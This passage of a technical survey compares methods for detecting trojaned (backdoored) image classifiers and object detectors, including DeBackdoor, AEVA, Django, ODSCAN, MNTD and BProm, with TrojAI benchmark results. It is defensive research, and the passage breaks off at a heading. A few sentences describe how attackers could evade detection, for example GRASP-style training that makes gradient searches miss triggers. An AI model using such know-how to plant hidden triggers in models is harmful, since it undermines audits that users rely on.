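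DeBackdoor can detect a trojaned model without finding the attacker's own trigger. On the three colour-image datasets, the textures of the patches it found had an average similarity of only 0.02 to 0.04 to the planted ones (1 means identical), but the patches usually had a higher success rate than the planted triggers. Popovic and colleagues conclude that planting one trigger also makes a model sensitive to a range of others. This probably explains why DeBackdoor caught every model in another test, where the trigger was a green meadow behind a ram and no template described meadows. An auditor can't count on finding substitute triggers in a detector, because triggers as specific as some of those in TrojAI round 13 leave fewer of them.

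Results were also weaker for some trojans that affect a single victim class. In classifiers of German traffic signs, DeBackdoor caught only 76% of these trojans with blended triggers and 74% with photo filters, but it caught all of those with patch triggers, the type that matters most for object detectors.

### AEVA: a search that sees only labels

Some interfaces return only a label, without probabilities. *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) presents a method for this case. The label changes only when an image crosses the decision boundary between two classes, so AEVA works with images close to that boundary.

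The auditor needs 40 clean images of each class. For each possible target class, AEVA takes images from the other classes and does the following with each:

1. It uses clean images of the target class to bring the image close to the boundary with that class.
2. It makes small random changes to the image and records which versions receive the target label. With 200 such samples, it estimates the gradient for that label.
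3. It uses these estimates to find a change that produces the target label with as little total alteration as possible.
4. It divides the change at each pixel by the total change and records the largest value, called the peak.

In a clean model, the change tends to spread over many pixels. If the target class belongs to a trojan, the change tends to concentrate in a high peak where the trigger would be, because altering those few pixels is the easiest way to get the target label. Guo and colleagues prove this concentration for two simplified types of model, in the limit of very many poisoned training examples. For ordinary deep networks, the evidence is experimental.

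One image often isn't enough to reveal a trojan. In a classifier with a 4 by 4 pixel trigger, 47% of the peaks for the trojan's target class fell within the range found for clean classes. If six images behave independently, the chance that all six peaks fall within that range is 0.47⁶, or about 1%. AEVA therefore keeps the highest peak for each target class.

It then takes the median of the classes' highest peaks and flags any class whose peak is more than four times the typical distance from that median. The model's other classes take the place of a clean reference model, so the method works only if most classes are clean. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed at 78.3% or above when fewer than three of the ten classes were targets, but the comparison became unreliable with three or more.

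Guo and colleagues tested AEVA on three image collections, with 240 trojaned and 240 clean classifiers for each. It correctly identified 91.7% to 96.7% of the trojaned models and 95.4% to 99.2% of the clean ones. A trojaned model counted as correctly identified only if AEVA flagged the true target class and no other. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy was at least 71.7% for patches smaller than 14 by 14 pixels, but AEVA could not identify the target class for larger ones.

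Working from labels takes many queries. With ten classes and 40 images per class, each target class has 9 × 40 = 360 images from other classes. If each image needs 200 samples for a gradient estimate, one round of estimates requires 72,000 queries per target class, or 720,000 for all ten, and the optimisation may need several rounds. AEVA's output, a suspicious class and a map of influential pixels, is also weaker evidence than a trigger that works on new images. The auditor could use the map to decide where to stamp candidate patches.

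B3D, which Dong and colleagues published in 2021, also estimates gradients from queries, but according to Guo and colleagues it needs the model's confidence scores. It reconstructs a patch for every target class and looks for a class whose patch is unusually small. In tests by Popovic and colleagues, DeBackdoor outperformed both AEVA and B3D. Against WaNet, AEVA was close to chance, and B3D beat chance only on handwritten digits. That comparison provides little evidence about detectors, because AEVA and B3D look for patches, while WaNet warps the whole image. AEVA also used less information than DeBackdoor because it ignored the probabilities.

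### What a detector's many boxes would change

DeBackdoor and AEVA have results only for image classifiers, and B3D is also a classifier method. To use any of them on a detector, an auditor would first have to decide what the search should measure, because a detector gives a set of class probabilities for each of thousands of boxes instead of one set per image.

For a misclassification, the auditor could take all boxes that overlap the victim object with an IoU of at least 0.5, then subtract the highest score for the true class from the highest score for the target class. An average over those boxes would be less sensitive, because a trigger may affect only a few of them. For a disappearance, the search could lower the highest score for the true class. For an appearance, it could raise the highest target-class score away from any real object. The auditor can compute all these measures from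 one query, but a trigger that improves one may not improve the others, so each effect needs its own search.

The detector's confidence filter can also hide a search's progress. A search for an appearance trigger would have no guidance until a false box crossed the confidence threshold. Disappearance triggers are easier to search for because the correct box remains visible while its confidence falls.

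DeBackdoor looks for one patch location that works across a set of images, each showing a single centred object. But in a street scene, a patch that must sit on a pedestrian has to move and change size with the pedestrian, so the search should vary the patch's position relative to the object's box instead of its position in the image. AEVA would also need a rule for deciding whether a slightly shifted box is still the same box.

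The largest difference is the number of searches. COCO's 80 classes make 80 × 79 = 6,320 pairs of victim and target, or 6,480 if background can also be a victim or target. At 320,000 queries per pair, DeBackdoor would need about 2.1 billion queries, which would take more than six years at ten images per second. If the auditor assumed that the trojan affects every victim class, 80 searches would be enough, but they would still take about a month. These estimates assume that a detector needs no more steps than a small classifier, which may be optimistic.

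### Narrowing down the classes

An auditor can avoid most of these searches by first finding out which classes a trojan might connect. Two scanners built for detectors, ODSCAN and Django, begin with a probe for this purpose that takes little compute. The probes don't need gradients, but they need the class scores of boxes before NMS, which many interfaces don't provide.

ODSCAN probes a model by stamping objects with the random patches described in the previous section. To rank the pairs of classes, it collects the boxes that overlap the stamped objects with an IoU of at least 0.5 and averages their scores for every other class. It then shortlists the five pairs with the highest averages. In one trojaned model from TrojAI round 10, the attacker's trigger made the detector classify horses as bears. When Cheng and colleagues stamped random patches on horses, "bear" had the highest average score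 after "horse".

The probe also treats background as a class, so it can find objects that appear where there was only background. The signal is much weaker in that case because most background boxes don't respond. In a model from round 13, the target class again ranked second, after background, but its average score was extremely small.

Cheng and colleagues checked how often the probe's shortlist included the true pair, using 12 trojaned models for each of three effects. A shortlist of two pairs included it for 7 models with misclassification trojans, 10 with disappearance trojans and 11 with appearance trojans. With five pairs, the counts were 12, 12 and 11, and a shortlist of ten did no better. The probe normally takes 30 samples per class, or 2,400 queries for the 80 classes of COCO.

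Thirty random patches per class can be too few. In one model with an appearance trojan, none of them resembled the trigger enough to make the target class stand out, and Cheng and colleagues had to increase the number to 500 per class before one did. For COCO, that would mean 40,000 queries, still far fewer than a single DeBackdoor search uses.

The shortlist also cut the full ODSCAN scanner's average scan time from 8,565 seconds to 449 in a test on 12 clean and 12 trojaned models. The scanner caught 11 trojans both with and without the probe. However, the probe can't replace the rest of the scan because it returns five pairs for every model, clean or trojaned.

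*Django*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, describes a probe that uses only clean images, without patches. It relies on leakage, which means that a trojaned model tends to give the target class higher scores on objects of the victim class even when the trigger is absent. The auditor runs clean images of each class through the detector and lists the five highest-scoring classes for each predicted box. If another class appears on at least half of the lists for a given class, the auditor keeps it as a possible target. Shen and colleagues assume ten clean images per class, so COCO's 80 classes would take at most 800 queries.

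| Training images | Average number of class pairs before the probe | After the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic traffic signs | 2,602 | 47 |
| DOTA_v2 aerial images | 306 | 51 |
| COCO photographs | 6,320 | 93 |

The probe cuts the number of class pairs by 83% to 98% and kept the true pair in over 88% of the trojaned models on each dataset. In the others, a search limited to the remaining pairs would test the wrong classes and miss the trojan. The starting number for COCO equals 80 × 79, so it seems to exclude background. To also check whether each class can be made to vanish, an auditor would have to add 80 pairs, almost as many as the probe leaves.

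The number of pairs that must be kept also depends on the type of detector. For SSD and DETR models, keeping fewer than 100 pairs was enough to include the true one most of the time, while Faster R-CNN models needed around 200. Shen and colleagues suggest that Faster R-CNN's two-stage training makes the leakage less prominent. They tested the probe on misclassification and disappearance trojans, so its value for appearance and box-shift trojans is unknown.

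The probe also speeds up scanning outside Django. Shen and colleagues added it to three scanners adapted from image classification, each of which had taken more than an hour per model. The scanners' average times fell to between about 5 and 48 minutes, depending on the scanner and the detector.

Some pairs will make either shortlist just because the classes look alike. For example, a clean detector may often rank "truck" among its top five classes for a car. The auditor could run the same probe on a clean reference model with the same classes and prioritize pairs that score much higher on the suspect model. Neither team does this, but it would take only a few thousand more queries and might move a planted pair up the list.

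A shortlist makes a search by queries more realistic. At 320,000 queries per pair, ODSCAN's five pairs would take 1.6 million queries, or about 44 hours at ten images per second. The 93 pairs that Django's probe leaves for COCO would take about 34 days. Both methods avoid running so many queries by using the model's gradients for the search itself.

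## Reconstructing a trigger from the model's gradients

An auditor who has the model file can search for a trigger far more efficiently than one who can only send queries. For example, a colour patch of 30 by 30 pixels has 2,700 values. An auditor using queries would need to change these values one at a time to learn how each affects the score of a "car" box, which takes 2,700 queries for a single step of the search. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, finds all 2,700 effects in one backward pass through the network.

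This kind of search, called trigger inversion, starts from an arbitrary pattern and adjusts it until the model misbehaves, so it can find triggers that aren't on any list. Such a search is needed for the TrojAI detectors because their triggers are polygons with three to eight sides and random colours and textures. The search is also short. When Shen and colleagues tested older inversion methods on these detectors, they allowed 100 steps for each pair of victim and target classes. If each step uses ten images, that is 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes, compared with 320,000 queries for DeBackdoor.

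Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competition, especially as the models grew larger. Researchers first developed it for image classifiers, and it worked poorly on detectors until they changed what the search minimises.

### Neural Cleanse and its size penalty

Many inversion methods build on Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019. For a given victim class and target class t, it looks for a mask m and a pattern p that minimise

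average of L(f(x′), t) + β‖m‖₁, where x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

Here x is a clean image of the victim class and f is the classifier. The mask works as it does in BEAGLE. L is the cross-entropy loss, −log q, where q is the probability the model assigns to the target class. The loss is 0 when q is 1, 2.3 when q is 0.1, and 23 when q is 10⁻¹⁰. The term ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask values, which roughly measures the trigger's area, and β sets its weight.

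The size penalty makes the search favor the smallest pattern that works. Without it, the search could succeed on any model by covering the whole image with a picture of the target class. The pattern usually has to be large on a clean model because it must overcome the real features of the object, but a small patch can be enough on a trojaned model because the attacker trained the model to respond to one. The auditor repeats the search for every pair of classes and considers the model trojaned if any pair yields an exceptionally small trigger.

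Later methods refined this idea. Tabor adds penalties for scattered triggers and for triggers that cover the object, while Pixel represents the pattern so that it is easier to optimise. ABS first stimulates individual neurons to find suspicious ones, then uses them to guide the search. All four methods were designed for classifiers. Both teams that later built inversion methods for detectors used them as baselines.

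### Why the average loss misleads the search

The confidence filter and NMS block gradients, so inversion on a detector has to use the pre-NMS predictions. Shen and colleagues averaged the loss over every predicted box that overlaps the victim object with an IoU of at least 0.5, and found that this loss did not indicate whether the trigger worked. In a Faster R-CNN model with a disappearance trojan, the loss fell below 0.1 while the ASR was still zero. In a model with a misclassification trojan, the loss stayed above 10 throughout the search, and the ASR remained low or fell.

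To find the cause, they stamped the attacker's real trigger on an image and measured how each box responded. In one model with a misclassification trojan, only ten of the 84 boxes around the victim object responded. In the other 74, the probability of the target class rose by no more than 10⁻¹⁰ on average.

Suppose the target class has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ in each of those 74 boxes. Each then has a loss of 23, so the average over all 84 can't fall below about 20, even with a trigger that flips the other ten perfectly. The attack would succeed, since one confident box is enough to put the target class in the output, but the loss would be high enough to look like a failure. The unresponsive boxes also dominate the gradient, so each step adjusts the trigger mainly to lower the loss on boxes that will never flip.

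With a disappearance trojan, the average loss makes the search seem closer to finished than it is. In the example that Shen and colleagues examined, 85% of the boxes around the object already had a high background score without the trigger, and the trigger raised that score only in the remaining 15%. If the background probability in that 15% were still 0.5, each of those boxes would have a loss of 0.69, but the average over all boxes would be only about 0.1, even though the detector still reported the object.

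Shen and colleagues call this problem loss misalignment. It helps explain why their adapted version of Neural Cleanse was only 58% accurate on the TrojAI detectors, where guessing would get about half right.

### Django's Gaussian focus loss

Django, which Shen and colleagues presented in 2023 as the first trigger inversion framework for object detectors, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. The weights are meant to favour boxes that are close to flipping but haven't flipped yet. For box k, the Gaussian focus loss is

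−IoU(bₖ, b*) · φ(qₖ^γ; μₖ, σₖ) · log qₖ

The last factor, with the minus sign, is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, where qₖ is the box's confidence score for the target class. The first factor is the overlap between the predicted box bₖ and the victim object's labelled box b*, so a box that fits the object closely gets more weight.

The middle factor, φ, is the height of a bell curve with centre μₖ and width σₖ. It gives the most weight to boxes whose confidence, raised to a power γ, is near μₖ. Shen and colleagues adapted this idea from focal loss, which trains detectors by giving more weight to the boxes they get wrong. An auditor needs nearly the opposite weighting, because a trojan usually acts on the boxes that are easiest to flip.

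The curve starts with its centre at 0.1 and a width of 2. It is then almost flat, with a height of 0.20 at the centre and 0.18 at a confidence of 1, so all boxes around the object have a similar influence apart from the effect of their overlap. As the search proceeds, the centre moves up and the curve narrows. For example, if the centre reached 0.5 and the width 0.1, with γ = 1, a box with a confidence of 0.5 would have a weight of about 4, while boxes at 0.01 or 0.95 would have weights below 0.001. The search would then concentrate on boxes that are about to flip, and give almost no weight to those that are far from flipping or already in the target class. Excluding boxes already in the target class matters most for disappearance trojans, where most boxes already belong to the background.

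Shen and colleagues optimise μₖ and σₖ together with the trigger, but the formula alone doesn't produce the narrowing they describe. At the starting values, a wider curve lowers the total loss by giving every box a smaller weight, so plain gradient descent would widen the curve. Their program probably constrains or updates these parameters in some other way, which anyone rebuilding Django from the formula would have to work out.

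The curve's exact shape seems to matter less than whether it has a peak. In a test on 20 detectors, half of them with misclassification trojans, Django had a ROC-AUC of 0.95 with the bell curve and 0.90 with the sharper Laplace distribution. The best of three methods adapted from classifiers reached 0.70.

### How well Django works

Shen and colleagues tested Django on 168 training models from TrojAI rounds 10 and 13, of which 100 were clean and 68 had a misclassification or disappearance trojan. They used the probe described in the previous section to choose which pairs of classes to search. They report an average ROC-AUC of 0.913, although the six results in their table average 0.926. The baselines averaged about 0.59, not far above chance. The smallest gap between Django and a baseline was on Faster R-CNN models trained on aerial images, where Django scored 0.916 and ABS scored 0.875.

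The team also removed each of Django's two main parts in turn, using eight traffic-sign detectors of each type, half of them trojaned.

| Version | SSD | Faster R-CNN | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Django | 1.000 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Without the Gaussian focus loss | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Without the probe | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.625 |

These differences come from only eight detectors, four trojaned and four clean. They form 16 pairs, so a fall from 1.0 to 0.75 means that Django ranked four more pairs wrongly. The results without the probe also mostly reflect a lack of time. Those scans exceeded the one-hour limit, so Shen and colleagues stopped them and judged each model by what the search had found by then.

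Django was less accurate on object-appearance trojans, with a ROC-AUC of 0.8 in two tests with ten detectors each. Another test used ten detectors, half of them trojaned with an ordinary object as the trigger, which caused an error on a second object. Django reached 0.9 in this test by reconstructing a patch that closely resembled the trigger object. Shen and colleagues designed the method for fixed polygon triggers and left more complex ones to future work.

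### How ODSCAN shrinks the search

ODSCAN followed in 2024 from largely the same group at Purdue University. Cheng and colleagues wanted a single method for all four trojan effects, including box shifts. An image of 300 by 300 pixels contains about two billion possible boxes. In principle, the auditor would have to consider each one as a location for the trigger and as a location for the shifted box, and repeat this for every target class.

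ODSCAN avoids most of this work by treating a box shift as two changes of class, so the search can use the 8,732 boxes that an SSD model already computes. To check that these boxes cover the image well enough, Cheng and colleagues drew 100 random boxes and found that most overlapped one of the model's boxes with an IoU above 0.5.

The method also relies on the earlier observation that triggers rarely work far from the object they affect. In one model from round 13, the trigger changed an object's class from close by but had no effect from far away. In models where a distant trigger worked, a nearby one worked too, so a search around the objects could still find the trigger. An attacker who knew this could try to train a detector to respond only to distant triggers, which such a search would miss.

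The auditor also doesn't need to guess in advance where a false or shifted box will appear. ODSCAN starts by trying to flip all the boxes that might be involved. This warm-up stage minimises

warm-up loss = Σ Bᵢ · Lᵢ

where Lᵢ = −log qᵢ is the loss of box i for the target class. If the victim is a real object, Bᵢ is 1 for boxes that overlap it with an IoU of at least 0.5. If the victim class is background, Bᵢ is 1 for boxes that overlap the object less than that. All other boxes have a Bᵢ of −1, so the formula rewards the search for keeping them away from the target class.

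This loss has the same weakness as the plain average, and the warm-up may not produce a working trigger. However, it makes the few boxes that the trojan can flip stand out slightly from the rest. The second stage, dynamic box selection, uses each box's confidence in the target class as its weight:

selection loss = Σ Bᵢ · qᵢ · Lᵢ

If one box has a confidence of 0.1 and another is stuck at 10⁻¹⁰, their losses during the warm-up are 2.3 and 23, so the stuck box counts ten times as much as the more promising one. In the second stage, the promising box counts 100 million times as much as the stuck one.

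The program has to treat the weight qᵢ as a constant when it calculates the gradient. Otherwise, if a box's confidence is below about 0.37, the search could reduce the loss by pushing that confidence towards zero, which is the opposite of what the auditor wants.

Cheng and colleagues demonstrated both stages on an SSD model with an object-appearance trojan, using the trigger's true position and shape in the search. The loss fell slowly during 20 rounds of warm-up, then quickly during 10 rounds of selection, until the false boxes rose above the output threshold. On the 24 detectors used to test the probe, ODSCAN detected 11 of the 12 trojans with dynamic box selection and nine without it. A warm-up of 10 or 20 rounds worked best. With 30 rounds, too many boxes stood out, and ODSCAN detected only nine trojans.

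### A mask in the shape of a polygon

Some TrojAI triggers stop working if they are changed even slightly, which makes them hard to reconstruct. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, a model reports a small grey triangle as an object. They gave Neural Cleanse the triangle's position and size and the target class, but it produced a pattern that looked nothing like a triangle and rarely worked. ODSCAN's reconstruction closely resembled the triangle and succeeded on every test image.

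Neural Cleanse and ODSCAN differ in how they define the trigger's mask. Neural Cleanse sets the mask value of each pixel separately, which often leads to scattered specks. ODSCAN places the trigger inside a small square and cuts off the square's corners with four straight lines. Eight numbers set where these lines cross the sides, so the remaining shape can be a triangle, a rectangle, a trapezoid or another simple polygon.

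For the corner at (0, 0), suppose the line crosses the two sides at (x₁, 0) and (0, y₁). A pixel at (i, j) belongs to the trigger if

v = y₁i + x₁j − x₁y₁

is positive, and to the discarded corner if it is negative. A mask that jumped from 0 to 1 at the line would give the search no gradient to follow, so ODSCAN uses a smooth step:

H(v) = ½ tanh(γv) + ½

With γ = 10, this gives 0.98 at v = 0.2, 0.88 at v = 0.1 and 0.12 at v = −0.1. (This γ sets the steepness of the step and is unrelated to the γ in Django's loss.) The polygon mask is the product of four such steps, one for each corner. ODSCAN multiplies it by an ordinary mask that can remove individual pixels, which allows more complex shapes. ODSCAN can then use the gradient to adjust the lines as well as the colours of the pixels inside them.

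This mask made the largest difference to the number of trojans found. On the same 24 detectors, ODSCAN caught 11 of the 12 trojans with the mask but only six with just the square. The method can also handle some triggers that aren't simple polygons. Cheng and colleagues planted a hollow circle, an irregular polygon and a small traffic sign in separate models, gave ODSCAN the target class, and recovered patterns that worked every time.

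But a mask that suits small patches can prevent the reconstruction of other triggers. When the trigger was a random pattern scattered across the whole image, ODSCAN's reconstruction had an ASR of only 10%, even though the probe had found the right pair of classes. Without the polygon mask, the ASR rose to 100%.

The size of the square also affects how many trojans the method catches. By default, the square is 6% as wide as the image. Doubling that width reduced the trojans caught from 11 to 5, and a width of 25% reduced them to 3. Cheng and colleagues explain that the planted triggers are usually 5% to 10% as wide as the image, and that a much larger square makes it harder to reconstruct the precise trigger. The default therefore suits the TrojAI models, but an auditor with a detector from an unknown source would have to repeat the search with several sizes, and possibly without the polygon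 mask.

### How well ODSCAN works

Cheng and colleagues tested ODSCAN on the training models from both TrojAI rounds. It detected 123 of the 129 trojaned models (95.35%) and raised false alarms on 8 of the 136 clean ones (5.88%), for an overall accuracy of 94.72%. Neural Cleanse, Tabor, Pixel and ABS detected 18% to 35% of the trojaned models, with accuracies of 56% to 62%.

ODSCAN found all 15 box-shift trojans, 50 of 52 misclassification trojans and 44 of 47 disappearance trojans. It did slightly worse on object-appearance trojans, finding 14 of 16, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to complex triggers that the probe's random patches can miss. These counts include one more trojaned model than the overall percentages do.

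The two papers divide the TrojAI models into similar groups, so their results can be set side by side.

| Training images and detector | Django: ROC-AUC | ODSCAN: ROC-AUC | Django: minutes per model | ODSCAN: minutes per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, SSD | 0.916 | 0.844 | 14 | 8 |
| Traffic signs, Faster R-CNN | 0.875 | 0.896 | 35 | 13 |
| Traffic signs, DETR | 0.916 | 1.000 | 4 | 3 |
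| Aerial images, SSD | 1.000 | 0.929 | 11 | 4 |
| Aerial images, Faster R-CNN | 0.916 | 0.938 | 24 | 10 |
| COCO, SSD | 0.931 | 0.938 | 25 | 4 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | Not tested | 1.000 | Not tested | 7 |

Neither ODSCAN nor Django is clearly more accurate. Some groups contain only about a dozen models, so a single error can change a score by several points. The tests also differed, because ODSCAN had to detect all four effects and Django only two. ODSCAN was faster in every group, probably because its probe leaves far fewer pairs of classes to search. The 50-hour scans mentioned earlier were by Neural Cleanse, Tabor and Pixel, which searched every pair.

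The accuracy of 94.72% may slightly overstate ODSCAN's performance. ODSCAN flags a model if a recovered trigger exceeds cut-offs for both success rate and confidence, and Cheng and colleagues chose those cut-offs using TrojAI training models. But they also tested ODSCAN on detectors they had trained themselves. For the global misclassification attack from *BadDet*, they trained ten trojaned and ten clean models of each type. ODSCAN classified every SSD and Faster R-CNN model correctly. It missed one of the ten trojaned YOLOv3 models and flagged none of the clean ones.

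ODSCAN was also 95% accurate on the 20 KITTI detectors mentioned at the start. In another set of tests, the trigger was two ordinary objects appearing together, and the attacker had changed only the labels of the training images. It found 39 of these 40 trojans, again with no false alarms. As with Django, the recovered patch resembled one of the objects.

A recovered trigger can also help repair a detector. Cheng and colleagues stamped ODSCAN's triggers on clean images, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned trojaned SSD and Faster R-CNN models on these images. This reduced the ASR of misclassification, appearance and box-shift trojans to almost zero while keeping accuracy on clean images high. Fine-tuning without the triggers worked only against box shifts.

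### Scores on the TrojAI leaderboard

The leaderboard is a stricter test because NIST ran the programs on hidden models.

| Round | ODSCAN: ROC-AUC | Best other entry: ROC-AUC | ODSCAN: cross-entropy | Best other entry: cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.951 | 0.963 | 0.212 | 0.168 |
| 13 | 0.926 | 0.763 | 0.283 | 0.585 |

ODSCAN came second in round 10 and first in round 13, where it was the only entry to reach the target cross-entropy of below 0.34. Its ROC-AUC of 0.926 on the hidden models is close to its average of 0.935 on the training models, so its settings seem to carry over to new detectors of the same kind. Cheng and colleagues report a lead of 21.4% in round 13, which is a relative gain equal to an absolute difference of 0.163 in ROC-AUC. They also report that the best method based on analysing a model's weights reached only 0.694 in that round.

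According to the programme's final report, by Reese and colleagues, the winning entry in round 10 was a customised version of ODSCAN from Cheng's own group. Cheng and colleagues suspected instead that the winner had combined trigger inversion with a meta-classifier, a program trained on many clean and trojaned models to tell them apart. They thought this method had scored 0.963 on the uniform models of round 10 and then 0.763 on the more varied ones in round 13. But the two scores belong to different teams, so they do not show that any rival's method got worse.

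The main table in NIST's *Results* lists only each team's entry with the lowest cross-entropy. Because teams could submit repeatedly, these scores may be somewhat better than the methods would achieve on fresh models. NIST warns that the results apply only to the dataset used in the test and do not measure a method's general quality.

### Research since ODSCAN

Django (2023) and ODSCAN (2024) were both tested on SSD, Faster R-CNN and DETR, and ODSCAN was also tested on YOLOv3. The newest of these detectors, DETR, appeared in 2020. Wang and colleagues still named ODSCAN as the trigger inversion method in their August 2026 review of defences for detectors.

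Inversion for image classifiers is no longer limited to patches. Reese and colleagues describe UNICORN, which also learns a transformation of the image, so it can reconstruct triggers such as a change in the image's frequencies. Across eight types of attack, the triggers it reconstructed had an average ASR of 95.6%. A version for detectors would still have to address loss misalignment, because the unresponsive boxes would dominate the average whatever form the trigger took.

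Attackers can also make the gradients less helpful. A trojaned model's output often changes little when the trigger changes slightly, so the search only has to get close to the trigger. GRASP, an attack that Reese and colleagues discuss for image classifiers, trains the model so that its output changes more sharply around the trigger. Gradient searches then tend to miss the trigger, although it still works.

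Two newer methods for object detectors don't reconstruct a trigger. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* checks at run time whether a detector's output stays the same when the background changes. Wang and colleagues compare the suspect detector's pre-NMS predictions on clean images with what they would expect from a clean model.

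## Comparing a suspect with clean models without a trigger

A detector processes every image with the same weights, so the training that plants a trojan can also change how the detector responds to clean images. Django's probe uses one such change, the leakage of the target class into predictions on clean images. If such changes are large enough to separate trojaned models from clean ones, an auditor can detect a trojan without knowing or finding its trigger.

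Such a test would be most useful for triggers that a search can't reconstruct. ODSCAN looks for a small polygon near an object, but a test on clean images works the same way whether the trigger is a polygon, a mug or two objects together. It can also be fast. The meta-classifiers that Shen and colleagues tested took a few seconds per model, while Django took minutes. But the test gives the auditor a score instead of a trigger, so the auditor can't reproduce a failure to show others.

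The score also needs a reference, because even clean models differ from one another. Researchers have used a collection of clean and trojaned models, the class counts of the training data, and a second component of the suspect model.

### Learning from example models

An auditor who has many models known to be clean or trojaned can train a meta-classifier to tell them apart. A widely used method is MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), which Xiaojun Xu and colleagues published in 2021. The auditor sends the same query images to every model and joins each model's outputs into one list. With ten queries and a ten-class image classifier, the list has 100 numbers. The meta-classifier uses this list to estimate the probability that the model is trojaned.

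Ordinary photographs make poor queries, because trojaned and clean models respond to them in almost the same way. MNTD therefore learns the queries together with the meta-classifier. Let fⱼ be the j-th example model, yⱼ its label (1 for trojaned, 0 for clean), z₁ to zₖ the queries and g the meta-classifier. Training minimises

Σⱼ L(g(fⱼ(z₁), …, fⱼ(zₖ)), yⱼ)

over both the weights of g and the pixels of the queries, where L is the cross-entropy loss. Each training step has three parts:

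1. The program runs the queries through an example model and passes the outputs to g.
2. It compares g's estimate with the model's true label.
3. Backpropagation carries the error back through g, whose weights change, and then through the example model to the queries, whose pixels change. The example model itself stays fixed.

The queries gradually turn into patterns that clean and trojaned models respond to differently. They don't have to look like photographs. The auditor needs gradients only for the example models, so the suspect can be a black box that returns scores.

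Universal Litmus Patterns (Kolouri et al., 2020) also trains the queries and the classifier together. The trained queries are named after litmus paper because the same few patterns are used to test every new model.

A meta-classifier can learn only from the trojans in its example models, so the auditor has to plant many kinds. According to *Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), this is why MNTD needs hundreds of example models, and the paper's comparison uses 256.

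### BProm: adapting the suspect to another task

Huang and colleagues wanted to reduce that number. Their method, BProm, measures how well the suspect adapts to an unrelated task. It uses visual prompting, which changes the input but not the model. The auditor shrinks an image from the unrelated task, surrounds it with a border of adjustable pixels and feeds the result to the model. With a suitable border, a classifier trained on everyday photographs can sort handwritten digits, giving one of its existing labels to every 3 and another to every 4.

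A trojan should make this adaptation harder. If a trigger can turn any class into the target class, the target's region in the model's internal feature space borders every other class's region. Huang and colleagues argue that this layout is hard to match with the classes of a clean dataset, so the adapted model makes more mistakes. In a test on CIFAR-10 classifiers, the adapted model was 33% accurate when the trojan had one target class, 24% with two and 23% with three. For traffic-sign classifiers, accuracy fell from 27% with one target class to 20% with two or three.

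The full procedure adds a meta-classifier:

1. The auditor trains about 20 example models on a small clean sample of the suspect's task. Some are clean, and the others carry trojans of a single type.
2. For each example model, the auditor uses gradients to learn a border for the new task, which is sorting the photographs in a dataset called STL-10.
3. The auditor sends the same bordered test images to every example model, joins the outputs and trains a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) to recognise the trojaned ones.
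4. For the suspect, the auditor learns a border with an optimisation method that needs only output scores, then gives the outputs for the same test images to the random forest.

On CIFAR-10 classifiers, BProm had a ROC-AUC of 1.0 for both patch triggers and blended overlays, while MNTD had 0.92 and 0.955. BProm needs few example models because it looks for one general effect of trojans instead of learning many specific ones. Even with a single example model and no clean data from the suspect's task, it had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 on traffic signs. Flagging every model would give an F1 score of 0.67 if half of them were trojaned.

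Huang and colleagues tested BProm only on image classifiers, and only against trojans that send every class to one target. Many trojans in detectors affect a single victim class. With such a trojan, the target class's region needs to border only one other region, so the adaptation might work almost as well as on a clean model.

### Meta-classifiers on object detectors

A detector's output is much larger than a classifier's. For one query, an SSD detector for COCO returns 8,732 boxes with 81 class scores each, counting background as a class, for a total of 707,292 scores. A meta-classifier trained on a few dozen examples would have trouble learning from so many numbers unless the auditor condensed them first.

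Shen et al. and Cheng et al. ran meta-classifiers on TrojAI detectors as baselines for Django and ODSCAN, respectively. They used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the models into five groups and scores each group with a meta-classifier trained on the other four. Shen et al. also tested a form of weight analysis that doesn't run the model. It condenses the weights into a few features by matrix factorisation and trains a classifier on them.

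| Training images and detector | MNTD (Shen and colleagues) | Weight analysis (Shen and colleagues) | MNTD (Cheng and colleagues) | Universal Litmus Patterns (Cheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, SSD | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Traffic signs, Faster R-CNN | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Traffic signs, DETR | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Aerial images, SSD | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
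| Aerial images, Faster R-CNN | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| COCO, SSD | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | Not tested | Not tested | 0.91 | 0.71 |

In Cheng and colleagues' tests, MNTD had an average ROC-AUC of 0.73 and Universal Litmus Patterns had 0.61, compared with 0.935 for ODSCAN. Shen and colleagues reported lower averages of 0.53 for MNTD and 0.59 for weight analysis.

Shen and colleagues explain the better results on COCO by the number of models, since they had over 60 for COCO but only about 30 for each of the other collections. Cheng and colleagues instead attribute the results to shared training data. All COCO models learned the same classes, whereas each traffic-sign model learned a small selection from thousands of signs, so the same output number refers to a different sign in each model.

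In Cheng and colleagues' own results, MNTD did better on the aerial models, which also share a training set, than on the traffic-sign models. This suggests that shared training data helps, although there were only 15 aerial models of each type and around 30 sign models. Shen and colleagues' results show no such pattern.

With so few models, the scores are also unreliable. MNTD scored 0.39 on the aerial SSD models in one paper and 0.81 in the other. Its score of 0.17 on DETR means it usually ranked trojaned models as less suspicious than clean ones. Cross-validation on a small collection can cause this. If one group happens to contain most of the trojaned models, the meta-classifier trains mainly on clean models and then tends to classify the models in that group as clean.

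More data from TrojAI did not make weight analysis competitive. The best weight-analysis entry in round 13 had a ROC-AUC of 0.694. Outside a competition, the main obstacle is obtaining the example models. To audit one downloaded detector, a user would have to train dozens of others with the same classes and plant trojans in about half of them.

### DistScan: counting predictions by class

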